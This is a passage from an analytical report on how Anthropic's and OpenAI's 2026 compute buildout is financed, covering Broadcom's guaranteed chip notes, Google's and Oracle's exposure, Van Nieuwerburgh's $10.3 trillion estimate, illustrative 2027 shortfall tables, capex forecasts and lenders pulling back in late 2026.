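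The SPV borrowed by issuing three kinds of notes. The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, describes who bought the two senior kinds.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Buyers | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Banks | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Investors in asset-backed credit | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | – | No |

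The SPV also used some equity to buy the chips, according to Quartz (2026). If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips had to be sold, the losses would fall in this order:

1. The SPV's owners would lose their equity.
2. The B noteholders would lose next, because they receive nothing from the sale until the A1 and A2 noteholders have had all their money back.
3. Broadcom would cover any amount still owed on the A1 and A2 notes.
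4. The A1 and A2 noteholders would lose only if Broadcom failed to pay or the shortfall was larger than its guarantee.

The table below applies this order to three possible sale prices, assuming the SPV has drawn all $34.5 billion and repaid none of it. It leaves out the equity and the costs of the sale.

| Chips sell for | B noteholders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 noteholders lose if Broadcom cannot pay |
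|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Quartz describes the guarantee as covering the full balance of the senior notes, while Epoch AI reports a maximum of $29 billion. The difference hardly matters, because even with all $30 billion of senior debt outstanding, the limit would apply only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion.

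The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes, which gives a rough idea of how risky investors thought Anthropic was. If the A2 notes were perfectly safe and a default would make the B notes worthless, the extra interest would compensate investors for about a 2.5 percent chance of default each year. Investors who expected to recover part of their money could have accepted a higher risk. Even so, the price suggests that in June investors did not expect a shortfall in 2027 to lead to missed payments.

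The sale is also some evidence against Van Nieuwerburgh's judgment in March that such firms could not support large-scale financing on their own, because investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee. However, those investors had a claim on the chips, and the guaranteed debt was almost seven times as large.

### Google's guarantee for the buildings

Separate companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for the chips at five sites. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays rent to the company that owns each site, and that company repays its lenders. Google provides support in case Fluidstack stops paying.

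Epoch AI explains the arrangement in most detail for Lake Mariner, a site that the developer TeraWulf is building with $3.2 billion of debt. Fluidstack's initial lease there lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips. If Fluidstack misses its rent, Google can either pay the rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt. A termination payment could spare the lenders a loss but leave TeraWulf with an empty building. The lenders would lose money if Google's support fell short and the building sold for too little to cover the rest. In exchange for this support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

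Google's lease guarantee takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Epoch AI suggests that the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support help explain why the debt pays 7.75 percent, two percentage points more than the A2 notes.

### Oracle's exposure to OpenAI

Oracle is more directly exposed to OpenAI. It has agreed to supply OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity, which would cost about $185 billion to build at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt. That equals 23 percent of the projected 2026 capex of all five hyperscalers. About $126 billion would go to computing equipment and the rest to buildings and power.

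Oracle does not need to borrow the whole amount itself. A developer can borrow to put up a building and recover the cost through Oracle's rent, and a leasing company can do the same for chips. Either way, lenders rely on Oracle's credit. Oracle's ordinary bonds are claims on the whole company, so they don't show how much of the money is for OpenAI.

OpenAI's contract averages $60 billion a year, so Oracle would need just over three years of full payments to recover the construction cost, not counting electricity, staff or interest. If all the capacity opened on January 1, 2027, and OpenAI stopped paying a year later, Oracle would have collected less than a third of that cost. A default in 2027 would therefore be worse for Oracle than one in 2030.

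Oracle's shareholders would bear the first losses, because the company would still owe interest and rent. Landlords would be next if Oracle gave up its leases or could not pay the rent. If a landlord had borrowed 75 percent of a building's value, that value could fall by 25 percent before the landlord's lenders were at risk. Oracle's bondholders would go unpaid only if Oracle ran out of money, although their bonds would probably lose market value much earlier.

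Oracle could also rent the computers to someone else. That would work well if OpenAI had lost customers to a competitor that needed more capacity, but badly if demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

### Can the guarantors pay?

Hepp argues in Chicago Booth's review that Broadcom's guarantee has the same weakness. Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and Broadcom earns much of its money by selling AI chips. Used chips would also be worth less then, especially if several AI firms defaulted at once and lenders had to sell their chips at the same time. Senior noteholders have claims on Anthropic's payments, the chips and Broadcom's guarantee, and a slump in AI would weaken all three.

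Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers of the 2000s, which guaranteed debt backed by mortgages. Their guarantees lost value in the 2008 financial crisis, when investors needed them.

Broadcom's accounts support part of this argument. In the quarter that ended May 3, 2026, its semiconductor revenue rose 79 percent from a year earlier to $15.0 billion, out of total revenue of $22.2 billion. Broadcom attributed the growth mainly to custom chips and networking products for AI. Its five largest end customers accounted for about 45 percent of revenue. It had $19.6 billion in cash and $66.7 billion of debt, so it could not pay the $29 billion guarantee from its cash alone.

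But Broadcom is safer than the comparison with bond insurers suggests, because it also has a large software business, which made an operating profit of $5.6 billion in the same quarter. The whole company generated $18.8 billion of operating cash flow in six months, so $29 billion is about nine months' worth. A chip slump would reduce its cash flow, but Broadcom could probably still honor this one guarantee and survive.

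Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit how much computing AI firms can get soon. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and by August 2026 Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt for the buildout. Investors were willing to lend because Anthropic promised to lease the chips and suppliers took some of the risk, so Anthropic did not need the cash to buy them. Epoch AI expects later deals to become larger and cheaper if Anthropic pays on time and investors grow used to this kind of debt.

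Epoch AI considers the buildout a good test of lenders' confidence because much of the financing came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. But Broadcom announced the chip financing, which makes up about 70 percent of the debt, in June, and Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion by May. Negotiations may have started much earlier, but the investors who completed the deal had probably seen at least some of that growth.

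Hepp and Epoch AI could both be right, because suppliers' guarantees can make money easy to raise in 2026 and still fail in a later slump. The two disagree more about what happens as the deals multiply. In Epoch AI's view, each financing that goes well makes the next one easier, but Hepp's reasoning implies that each new guarantee also leaves the same supplier more exposed to the same slump.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. If Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion for each gigawatt, as it did for roughly the first one, it would be responsible for about $600 billion, or 16 years of operating cash flow at its early 2026 rate. Broadcom clearly can't guarantee that much, so other companies would have to provide guarantees, or lenders would have to accept a far larger share of debt without guarantees than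 the 13 percent they took in June.

By August, Broadcom was already seeking more money. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported talks with Apollo and Blackstone about more than $60 billion of debt for Anthropic and other customers. Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The loan increases Broadcom's exposure to a company whose debts it already guarantees.

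### Who holds the debt

In Hepp's stress test of the wider market, a severe fall in the value of AI companies causes credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion. Private-credit funds and other specialized lenders would lose money first and pass losses on to pension plans, university endowments and some insurers. Banks tend to hold safer debt, such as the A1 notes they bought in the Anthropic deal. Hepp expects the losses to emerge slowly, because funds rarely trade these loans and can renegotiate them in private.

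Van Nieuwerburgh attributes a larger role to banks. As 许 reports from the podcast, companies have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through leases, SPVs and similar structures, and banks hold roughly half of it. Hepp's estimates total only about $545 billion, excluding the hyperscalers' ordinary bonds. The two may be counting different kinds of debt, and Hepp says private credit in particular is hard to measure.

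The higher figure would not necessarily mean larger losses for banks, since they could hold half of the debt and still be among the last to lose money. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh thought it premature to call AI infrastructure a systemic risk like those in past credit booms. *Financing the AI boom* also rated the risks to financial stability as moderate, but added that the boom could last only if AI firms met high expectations for their earnings.

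## September 2026: the paper's reasoning about 2027

In the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry will need revenue of about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn investors the return they expect. Schneider (2026) quotes the passage in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. It compares that target with OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined revenue of roughly $100 billion a year. From that starting point, "revenues would need to grow at roughly 80% per year".

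This passage is the closest to the prediction about 2027 among those that reporters quoted from the paper, but it is a weaker claim. It gives the growth that would justify the investment and doesn't forecast whether the firms will achieve it. It includes no figure for either firm's compute commitments, and its date is 2032.

The March draft has no prediction about 2027 either. It names the two firms only to explain that they lack public credit ratings, and it gives no revenue or costs for them. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, covers the September paper and Van Nieuwerburgh's remarks to journalists but doesn't mention a shortfall at either firm, and neither does 许's summary of the Brookings podcast. If the September draft compares the firms' commitments with their cash flows, it most likely does so in its later sections, on ownership and risk.

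Any comparison of the companies' commitments with their 2027 cash flows would probably use other people's numbers. Van Nieuwerburgh takes his figure for outside financing needs from Morgan Stanley and his figure for the hyperscalers' lease commitments from Moody's. He attributes the $100 billion to "current estimates", and it looks like a sum of annualized run rates, since OpenAI's was about $40 billion in the summer and Anthropic's was above $65 billion. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so a forecast of its 2027 cash flow has to start from leaked projections or outside estimates. On this evidence, the prediction is probably an inference that fits the paper's argument and that later coverage credited to Van Nieuwerburgh.

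### How the estimate reaches $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh starts with a campus that draws 200 megawatts. A sixth of the power goes to cooling and other overheads, which leaves enough for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the power supply $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Five such campuses draw a gigawatt and cost $41 billion.

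He expects American builders to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, more than three times the 57 gigawatts that Schneider gives as the current total. At $41 billion each, they would cost $7.5 trillion. Two additions explain the rest of the $10.3 trillion:

- He assumes that the cost per gigawatt rises by 4 percent a year, as 许 reports. This would add about $1.1 trillion if builders completed the same amount every year.
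- He counts early spending on another 118 gigawatts that will open after 2032. On the same assumption, this would account for the remaining $1.7 trillion.

His March estimate left out both additions and came to $8.2 trillion for 200 gigawatts. The estimate has since risen by a quarter, although the planned capacity has shrunk.

The total averages about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63 percent of GDP. Railroad construction, the next largest American investment boom on his list, averaged 2.2 percent between 1870 and 1890. He told the podcast that such comparisons are rough. The railroad figures leave out locomotives and rail cars, for example, and in some years they exceed 4 percent.

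Faster economic growth would not change the AI share much. According to 许, the share falls to about 3.5 percent if nominal GDP grows by 5 percent a year, and to about 3 percent if real growth reaches 4 percent. The pace of construction matters more. According to 第一财经's *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026), Goldman Sachs expected AI-related investment in the United States to reach $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Goldman may define AI investment differently, but based on its figure, spending would have to average more than twice the 2026 level over the following six years to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's total.

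The $3.7 trillion of revenue would give investors a 10 percent return, according to Brown. Ten percent of $10.3 trillion is about $1 trillion, so most of the revenue would presumably go to electricity, staff and the replacement of old chips. In a similar calculation, the research firm Gartner found that American AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by 2030 to earn 12 percent, and it expects less than $3.6 trillion, 第一财经 reports.

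These totals relate to 2027 only indirectly. Builders spend the money years before customers have paid for the computing it provides, and in 2027 the industry will still be near the start of the path to $3.7 trillion. A frontier AI firm that takes on new capacity that year has to pay for it from revenue that has had little time to grow.

### The premises behind a 2027 shortfall

The argument that OpenAI and Anthropic will run short in 2027 has four premises:

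1. Their compute bills are fixed.
2. The bills arrive in 2027.
3. Customer receipts grow more slowly than the bills.
4. Outside funding must fill the gap.

The contracts mostly support the idea that the bills are fixed, with exceptions such as Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX and Broadcom. Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, cites a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed how much computing to buy for 2027. He described assuming that revenue would keep growing and, according to the newsletter, acknowledged that a firm goes bankrupt if it buys too much and misses its revenue target.

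The 2027 date is based on delivery schedules, especially the August estimate of a $132 billion compute bill for OpenAI, and depends on the sites opening on time.

OpenAI's bills seem likely to grow faster than its receipts, while the opposite may be true for Anthropic. On the August schedule, OpenAI's bill would rise by 257 percent in 2027, but the company's own plan had revenue growing by less than about 83 percent. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its spending on computing, and Peck reports that the company has told investors to expect profitable quarters.

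Falling prices make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to increase revenue. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found that the quality-adjusted price of text models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to 第一财经. At that lower price, a firm has to sell nearly five times as much to earn the same revenue. Both companies have sold enough to increase revenue despite the decline, but their forecasts for 2027 depend on doing so again.

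Either firm could use its savings before seeking outside funding. A firm that rents its computing has few buildings or chips to borrow against, so it would then probably have to sell shares or turn to its suppliers. Suppliers already provide much of the industry's money. 第一财经 cites a Bank for International Settlements study of American companies in the AI supply chain, which found that 55.2 percent of the investment they received in 2021–2025 came from other companies in the chain. A cloud company that invests in a customer may soon get the cash back as payment for computing, but it also takes on the risk that the customer's shares will fall.

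Other investors may become less willing to invest. Peck describes an analysis by the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings of Stanford, who found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what the largest cloud companies have spent and what they have earned from AI since 2024. They think investors' patience "is likely to run out", but don't say that this will happen in 2027. Goldman Sachs also finds that AI revenue falls short of break-even, but is more optimistic about the eventual return.

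### Calculating the shortfall

The usual wording of the prediction, that commitments will exceed cash flows, is ambiguous. If "commitments" means the total value of the contracts, the prediction came true long ago, since OpenAI has signed for more than $700 billion and spends more cash than it takes in. If "cash flows" means operating cash flow, the comparison counts rented computing twice, because the firm has already subtracted those bills. A meaningful test compares all the cash that customers pay in one year with all the cash that the firm must spend:

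**shortfall = compute bills + other cash costs − customer receipts**

A hypothetical firm of roughly OpenAI's size owes $40 billion in 2027 for capacity that is already running and $60 billion for new sites that open on January 1. Its other costs are $20 billion. Customers paid it $40 billion in 2026 and pay 75 percent more in 2027, or $70 billion. The shortfall is $100 billion + $20 billion − $70 billion, or $50 billion.

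| Billions of dollars, 2027 (invented) | Compute bills | Other cash costs | Receipts | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| New sites open six months late | 70 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Six months late, and the firm has less to sell | 70 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Receipts grow by 100% | 100 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Receipts grow by 50% | 100 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Supplier defers a quarter of the new bill to 2029 | 85 | 20 | 70 | 35 |

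Late delivery changes the 2027 result most, even if it costs the firm $10 billion of sales. But this depends partly on the size of each change, and six months is a long delay. For smaller changes, the effects are closer:

- One month of delay reduces the shortfall by $5 billion.
- Ten percentage points of extra growth reduce it by $4 billion.
- A 10 percent cut in the new bill reduces it by $6 billion.

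A six-month delay would reduce the shortfall by $30 billion if the firm lost no sales. For the same reduction without a delay, receipts would have to grow by 150 percent, or the supplier would have to give up half the new bill for the year. The firm would have to triple its receipts to remove the shortfall through growth alone.

Over two years, growth matters more than delay. Suppose the compute bill stays at $100 billion in 2028, other costs rise to $25 billion, and receipts grow at the same rate as in 2027.

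| Billions of dollars (invented) | 2027 shortfall | 2028 shortfall | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts grow by 75% a year | 50 | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| Same growth, new sites six months late | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Receipts grow by 100% a year | 40 | −35 (a surplus) | 5 |
| Receipts grow by 50% a year | 60 | 35 | 95 |

Delaying delivery helps the firm only in 2027, while faster growth that year also gives it a larger base to grow from in 2028. The table is based on the assumptions that the delay doesn't reduce sales and that the contract runs for a fixed number of years from delivery, so the six months of payments the firm avoids in 2027 come due at the end of the contract. If the contract ended on a fixed date, the firm might never owe them.

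An investor deciding whether to cover the first year's shortfall would therefore care more about sales growth than about when a data center opens. At 100 percent growth, the firm needs $40 billion in 2027 and earns most of it back the next year. At 50 percent, it would ask the investor for another $35 billion.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The same formula gives very different results for the two firms. One way to estimate their 2027 receipts is to increase their summer 2026 run rates by 80 percent, the growth that Van Nieuwerburgh says the industry needs. This gives a run rate for mid-2027, which is roughly the revenue for that calendar year. Another way is to assume steady growth toward the firms' own projections for 2029, which Where's Your Ed At gives as $184 billion for OpenAI and $174 billion for Anthropic. That growth would be about 66 percent a year for OpenAI and 39 percent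 for Anthropic.

| Billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized run rate, summer 2026 | 40 | 65 |
| Compute bill | 132 | 46–70 |
| 2027 receipts at 80% growth | 72 | 117 |
| Left for other costs | −60 | 47 to 71 |
| 2027 receipts on the path to the firm's 2029 projection | 67 | 90 |
| Left for other costs | −65 | 20 to 44 |

OpenAI falls at least $60 billion short before it pays for anything besides computing. A six-month delay like the one considered earlier would cut its computing bill to $84.5 billion, but OpenAI would still fall short at both growth rates. The weak point in this calculation is the $132 billion bill, an outside estimate that implies a larger shortfall than OpenAI's own forecasts do.

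Anthropic could pay for its computing at both growth rates, but at the lower rate it might not be able to cover its other costs too. It lost $567 million from operations on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经. If computing took 55 percent of revenue, as it had in the first half, Anthropic's other costs were running at about $33 billion a year. If those costs stayed at that level, Anthropic would have $14 billion to $38 billion left over in 2027 at 80 percent growth. At 39 percent growth, the result would range from a shortfall of $13 billion to a surplus of $11 billion.

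These numbers are rough. Some of Anthropic's costs, such as shares it gives to employees, don't use cash, while others will rise as it grows. Its compute bill is for the year ending in September 2027, so it leaves out the last months of 2027, when more capacity may be running. But the two firms, which the prediction treats as a pair, are in very different positions. OpenAI will have a shortfall unless several things go better than planned, whereas Anthropic will have one only if its growth slows sharply or its spending speeds up.

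### Delays, new terms and resale

If the 2027 date is wrong, the most likely reason is probably that the buildout is delayed. In March Van Nieuwerburgh listed slow grid connections, local opposition and shortages of advanced chips among the risks to the buildout, and warned that tens of gigawatts of planned capacity might not all be built. A lack of financing can also delay a site. The computing company Nscale has a long-term agreement with Anthropic worth up to about $44.6 billion. When Nscale filed to sell shares in September, it had no binding commitments for the financing it needed to fulfill that agreement, 第一财经 reports. Anthropic presumably won't have to pay if Nscale cannot build.

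A delay has costs beyond lost sales. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a shortage of new capacity could make existing data centers more valuable, so a firm that needed a replacement might pay more for it. He also warns that lenders could lose money if a project opens with less computing capacity than they expected. The cash shortfall would then pass from the AI firm to the developer.

Suppliers may also accept less money to avoid a default. Suppose the supplier in the invented example can insist on its full $60 billion for 2027 or settle for $45 billion. If a default would leave it with nothing, it should settle once it thinks the chance of default is above 25 percent. If it could rent the capacity to someone else for $30 billion, it should settle only once it thinks the chance is above 50 percent.

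The possibility of resale therefore makes suppliers less willing to offer new terms. When demand for computing is strong, a frontier AI firm in trouble can resell its spare capacity, but its supplier has little reason to offer easier terms. When demand is weak, the supplier has more reason to renegotiate, but the capacity is harder to resell. Resale and renegotiation thus partly substitute for each other, and a forecast should not count the full benefit of both.

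Some suppliers have little room to settle for less because the payments have to cover debt, as they do for Anthropic's Broadcom-supported chips. A large cloud company that owns its data centers has more freedom. JRT Studio suggests that Amazon, Google or Microsoft might waive part of the bill in return for shares. That would solve the AI firm's cash problem, but the supplier would still need cash for its own bills, and the shares would be worth least if AI demand had fallen.

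Subleasing helps only if a firm has spare computing capacity, which it won't if it is using all of it to train models and serve customers at low prices. Suppose half of the invented firm's new capacity is idle and that half costs $30 billion a year. If another company rents it for 60 percent of its cost, the firm receives $18 billion and its shortfall falls from $50 billion to $32 billion. At 30 percent of cost, the shortfall would be $41 billion.

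JRT Studio doubts that anyone would buy OpenAI's capacity, and imagines a case where OpenAI cannot pay for it and Anthropic doesn't want it. Prices might fall sharply if several firms were in trouble at once.

In the podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh said that cheaper computing leads people to use much more of it, and quoted a data center developer who described the line of waiting uses as 12 miles long. That would help a firm sublet its capacity, because new users would appear as prices fell. But he also told reporters, according to Brown, that AI would have an oversupply "sooner or later", as every real estate cycle does, and that prices would then collapse. Demand could grow and prices could still collapse, since new uses may take years to develop while the rent is due every month. For a firm trying to get through 2027, resale would probably recover some of the cost but not most of it.

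### What Van Nieuwerburgh does not claim

Van Nieuwerburgh warns that high debt and uncertain demand could cause large losses if expectations change, but he does not predict a default by OpenAI or Anthropic, or a crisis in 2027. "These developments do not imply that financial distress is imminent," he writes in the September draft, as Schneider reports. He adds that high use of data centers, better models and strong growth in AI applications could produce stable cash flows.

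He also declines to call the boom a bubble, and his view of systemic risk is more cautious than the headline of Schneider's article suggests. According to 许, he still thought in the podcast that it was too early to call the risk systemic. He wants to know under what conditions it could become systemic, and how losses would then spread.

In the podcast, the interviewer, Aaron Klein of Brookings, likened the financing of data centers to the investment vehicles that failed in the 2008 subprime mortgage crisis. Van Nieuwerburgh accepted part of the comparison. He had told reporters that the opacity of today's SPVs was "somewhat reminiscent" of that period. But the earlier vehicles funded long-term mortgages with short-term loans, so they collapsed when lenders stopped renewing the loans. He said most data center deals match long-term debt to long-term assets.

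That answer applies more to the owners of the buildings than to the frontier AI firms. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to years of payments for computing, while many of Anthropic's customers can leave within weeks. Each firm has to keep making sales to pay for its compute contracts, though it doesn't have to refinance them every few months.

Van Nieuwerburgh says nobody yet has the measurements to tell whether the result of a fall in AI demand would look like 2001, when technology shares crashed and banks were largely unharmed, or like 2008. He proposes disclosing who owns each large project, who has lent to it, who has signed the lease and who has guaranteed the debt. He says the aim is to help investors price the risk and regulators see it early, without stopping the investment.

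He does not forecast an early slowdown in construction either. According to Brown, he told reporters that builders are "so gung-ho" that recent interest rate increases will not deter much construction. He expects too much capacity eventually, but gives no year.

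## October 2026: tighter credit and Mint's link to slower AI spending

In October 2026, Mint linked the prediction about OpenAI and Anthropic to Wall Street expectations that AI spending will slow. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) had already reported in July that some investors were quietly preparing for a slowdown. The link makes sense if a slowdown would take money away from the two firms, or if a shortage of money at the two firms would cause the slowdown. Either way, the link depends on what analysts mean by "slow", because most expect spending to keep rising.

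### Slower growth and an actual fall

The five hyperscalers' capex is on course to roughly double in 2026, to about $800 billion. The table shows what different growth rates would mean for 2027.

| Change in 2027 | Capex in 2027 | Difference from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| +100% (as in 2026) | $1,600 billion | +$800 billion |
| +50% | $1,200 billion | +$400 billion |
| +25% | $1,000 billion | +$200 billion |
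| 0 | $800 billion | 0 |
| −10% | $720 billion | −$80 billion |

If capex growth slowed from 100 percent to 50 percent, the hyperscalers would still increase their annual spending by $400 billion, about as much as in 2026. Even a 10 percent fall would leave capex at $720 billion, far above its 2025 level. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for as much as 17 gigawatts of new campuses, though some of the money goes to projects unrelated to AI. The hyperscalers would also keep their existing data centers, so their total capacity would almost certainly keep growing.

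A slowdown would affect chipmakers sooner. Their sales depend on what the hyperscalers spend each year, so if capex stayed at $800 billion, those sales would stop growing.

Annual spending can also keep rising after quarterly spending has stopped growing. JPMorgan's strategists Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum expect AI-related capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, and quarterly growth to slow almost to zero by early 2028, according to 张真 (2026), in *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？*. For example, if companies spent $275 billion, $325 billion, $375 billion and $425 billion in the four quarters of 2027, the year's total would be $1.4 trillion. If they then spent $425 billion in every quarter of 2028, that year's total would be $1.7 trillion, or 21 percent more, even though quarterly spending had not grown since the end of 2027.

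### Forecasts for 2027 and plans for 2026

Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reports that four tech giants plan to spend more than $740 billion in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $800.5 billion for all five hyperscalers, so the four are presumably those other than Oracle.

Most of the forecasts below appear in 环球网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026), a Chinese report on analysts' research from late November. The UBS figures are from Read's summary of the July Reuters story.

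| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Nearly double, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly growth near zero by early in the year | AI-related capex |
| Goldman Sachs | +50%, to $1.2 trillion | – | Hyperscalers |
| Entext | About +25% | – | Hyperscalers |
| UBS | +25% | +6% | Hyperscalers |
| Morgan Stanley | – | +12% | Cloud companies |
| Capital Economics | – | About −10% | AI investment |

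The forecasters define AI spending differently, which may explain part of the wide range for 2027. None of them expects spending to fall that year, but Capital Economics expects a fall in 2028. If Goldman's forecast for 2027 is right, a 10 percent fall the next year would leave spending at $1.08 trillion, still 35 percent above 2026. Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at Capital Economics, thinks the fall could take 0.1 percentage points off US growth and would do more damage to the Asian economies that supply the hardware.

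The investment firm Apollo, which helps finance Anthropic's chips, summarizes the consensus among analysts in *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*. Analysts expect hyperscalers' spending to double from about $1 trillion in 2026 to about $2 trillion in 2030, an average increase of 19 percent a year, with growth slowing sharply in 2027. Apollo warns that slower growth would leave the buildout more vulnerable to more expensive financing or growing political opposition.

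Two large Chinese companies have begun to reconsider their plans. Alibaba said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide, and Tencent is weighing how to get more out of its AI spending in 2028, 环球网 reports.

### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

In April 2025 the research firm Futuriom expected hyperscalers' capex to fall by 20 to 30 percent in 2026. Jander (2025), in *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026*, based this forecast on the companies' past behavior and thought they would need time to absorb what they had just built. Such a fall would have taken capex from about $400 billion in 2025 to between $280 billion and $320 billion. The current projection for 2026 is at least two and a half times that.

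Other forecasters correctly expected an increase but badly underestimated it.

| When | Forecast for 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $400 billion, for four companies | Wall Street expectations, in Nguyen and Bary's *A $400 billion bonanza?* |
| Late 2025 | $527 billion | Analysts' consensus, as Goldman Sachs reported it |
| January 2026 | $539 billion | Goldman Sachs's own forecast, in Fortune (2026) |
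| September 2026 | $800.5 billion, for five companies | Van Nieuwerburgh's projection |

In January, Goldman expected capex to grow by 36 percent in 2026 and to reach $629 billion in 2027. The companies now seem likely to exceed that 2027 forecast by about $170 billion in 2026. The companies' own plans were no more reliable. Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that they rose by 131 percent between May 2025 and May 2026. By August, Goldman strategists were calling the consensus for 2027 "likely too conservative", according to iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*.

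This record is a good reason to be skeptical of new slowdown forecasts, but the current situation differs in two ways. Part of the recent increase in spending reflects higher component prices, as Rike and Buchanan (2026) note in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, so spending has risen faster than the amount of computing it buys. More importantly, the earlier forecasts were about companies that could pay for most of their investment themselves, and they no longer can. In the three months before August 2026, Google spent $1.15 on AI chips, land and other large purchases for every dollar of cash its business generated, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also cited projections that all five hyperscalers would have negative free cash flow in 2027. Companies in that position can increase their spending only if lenders or shareholders fund it.

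### Lenders pull back

Global AI-related debt issuance fell 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited by Mills (2026) in *Wall Street hits its limit on debt-fueled AI spending*.

A single deal can change the monthly figures a lot. If the June figure includes the $34.5 billion financing for Anthropic's chips, that deal made up almost a third of it. A longer period gives a better idea of what is normal. Rike and Buchanan report that Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of new AI bonds and loans in the first nine months of 2026, or about $54 billion a month, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025. Goldman's count and the monthly figures may differ in what they include, but September looks weak even against this average.

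The neocloud CoreWeave suffered most visibly. In mid-October the yield on one of its unsecured bonds rose above 15 percent. A bond's yield rises when its market price falls, but the interest CoreWeave pays on its existing debt doesn't change. According to Rike and Buchanan, 96 percent of that debt carries 7 percent interest, because most of the customers behind it have top credit ratings. The higher yield shows roughly what CoreWeave would have to pay to borrow more without such backing. At 15 percent instead of 7, each $1 billion of new debt would cost it an extra $80 million a year.

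The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 60 percent chance of default within five years, or about 17 percent a year. For comparison, the extra interest on Anthropic's unguaranteed chip notes in June suggested a yearly risk of about 2.5 percent. Both estimates probably overstate the risk investors see, because investors also want to be paid for bearing it.

CoreWeave is vulnerable because it leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents out the computing power for shorter periods, to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) takes this explanation from the New York Times, which put the company's liabilities at $72 billion. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's reaction irrational, but the shares lost about a third of their value in two weeks, according to *The Big Problem With AI*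 (Baker, 2026).

Mills reports that banks were also pulling back to avoid lending too much to the same few companies. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit.

Some of that caution concerned OpenAI's suppliers. Oracle is developing a campus in New Mexico for OpenAI, and some of the $18 billion of bank loans behind it fell to prices that suggest lenders doubt they will be fully repaid. Fortune (2026) reports that Oracle already had nearly $130 billion of debt in August, plus $260 billion of lease commitments for AI projects that had not yet begun. Baker writes that the yield on Oracle's long-term bonds was approaching 9 percent in late October, which he calls junk territory. Rating agencies decide which bonds are junk, but a yield that high means investors see Oracle as a much riskier borrower than the other hyperscalers.

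Developers with little finished capacity have an even harder task. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls and OpenAI backs, has not completed a single data center. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, reports that it needs $174 billion of capital to deliver on contracts worth $430 billion, most of them with OpenAI, and that its plan to sell shares is on hold. AIStockWire's list of OpenAI's contracts includes only about $42 billion with companies other than Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, far too little to cover most of SB Energy's $430 billion. OpenAI may be getting the capacity through one of those three suppliers, or the list may be missing a very large commitment.

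Two other developers are far from their targets. Nebius has raised perhaps 20 percent of the roughly $250 billion it needs for five gigawatts, according to its chief executive. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, out of nearly 500,000 planned. Anthropic can cancel its contract with Nscale if a major project in West Virginia runs late.

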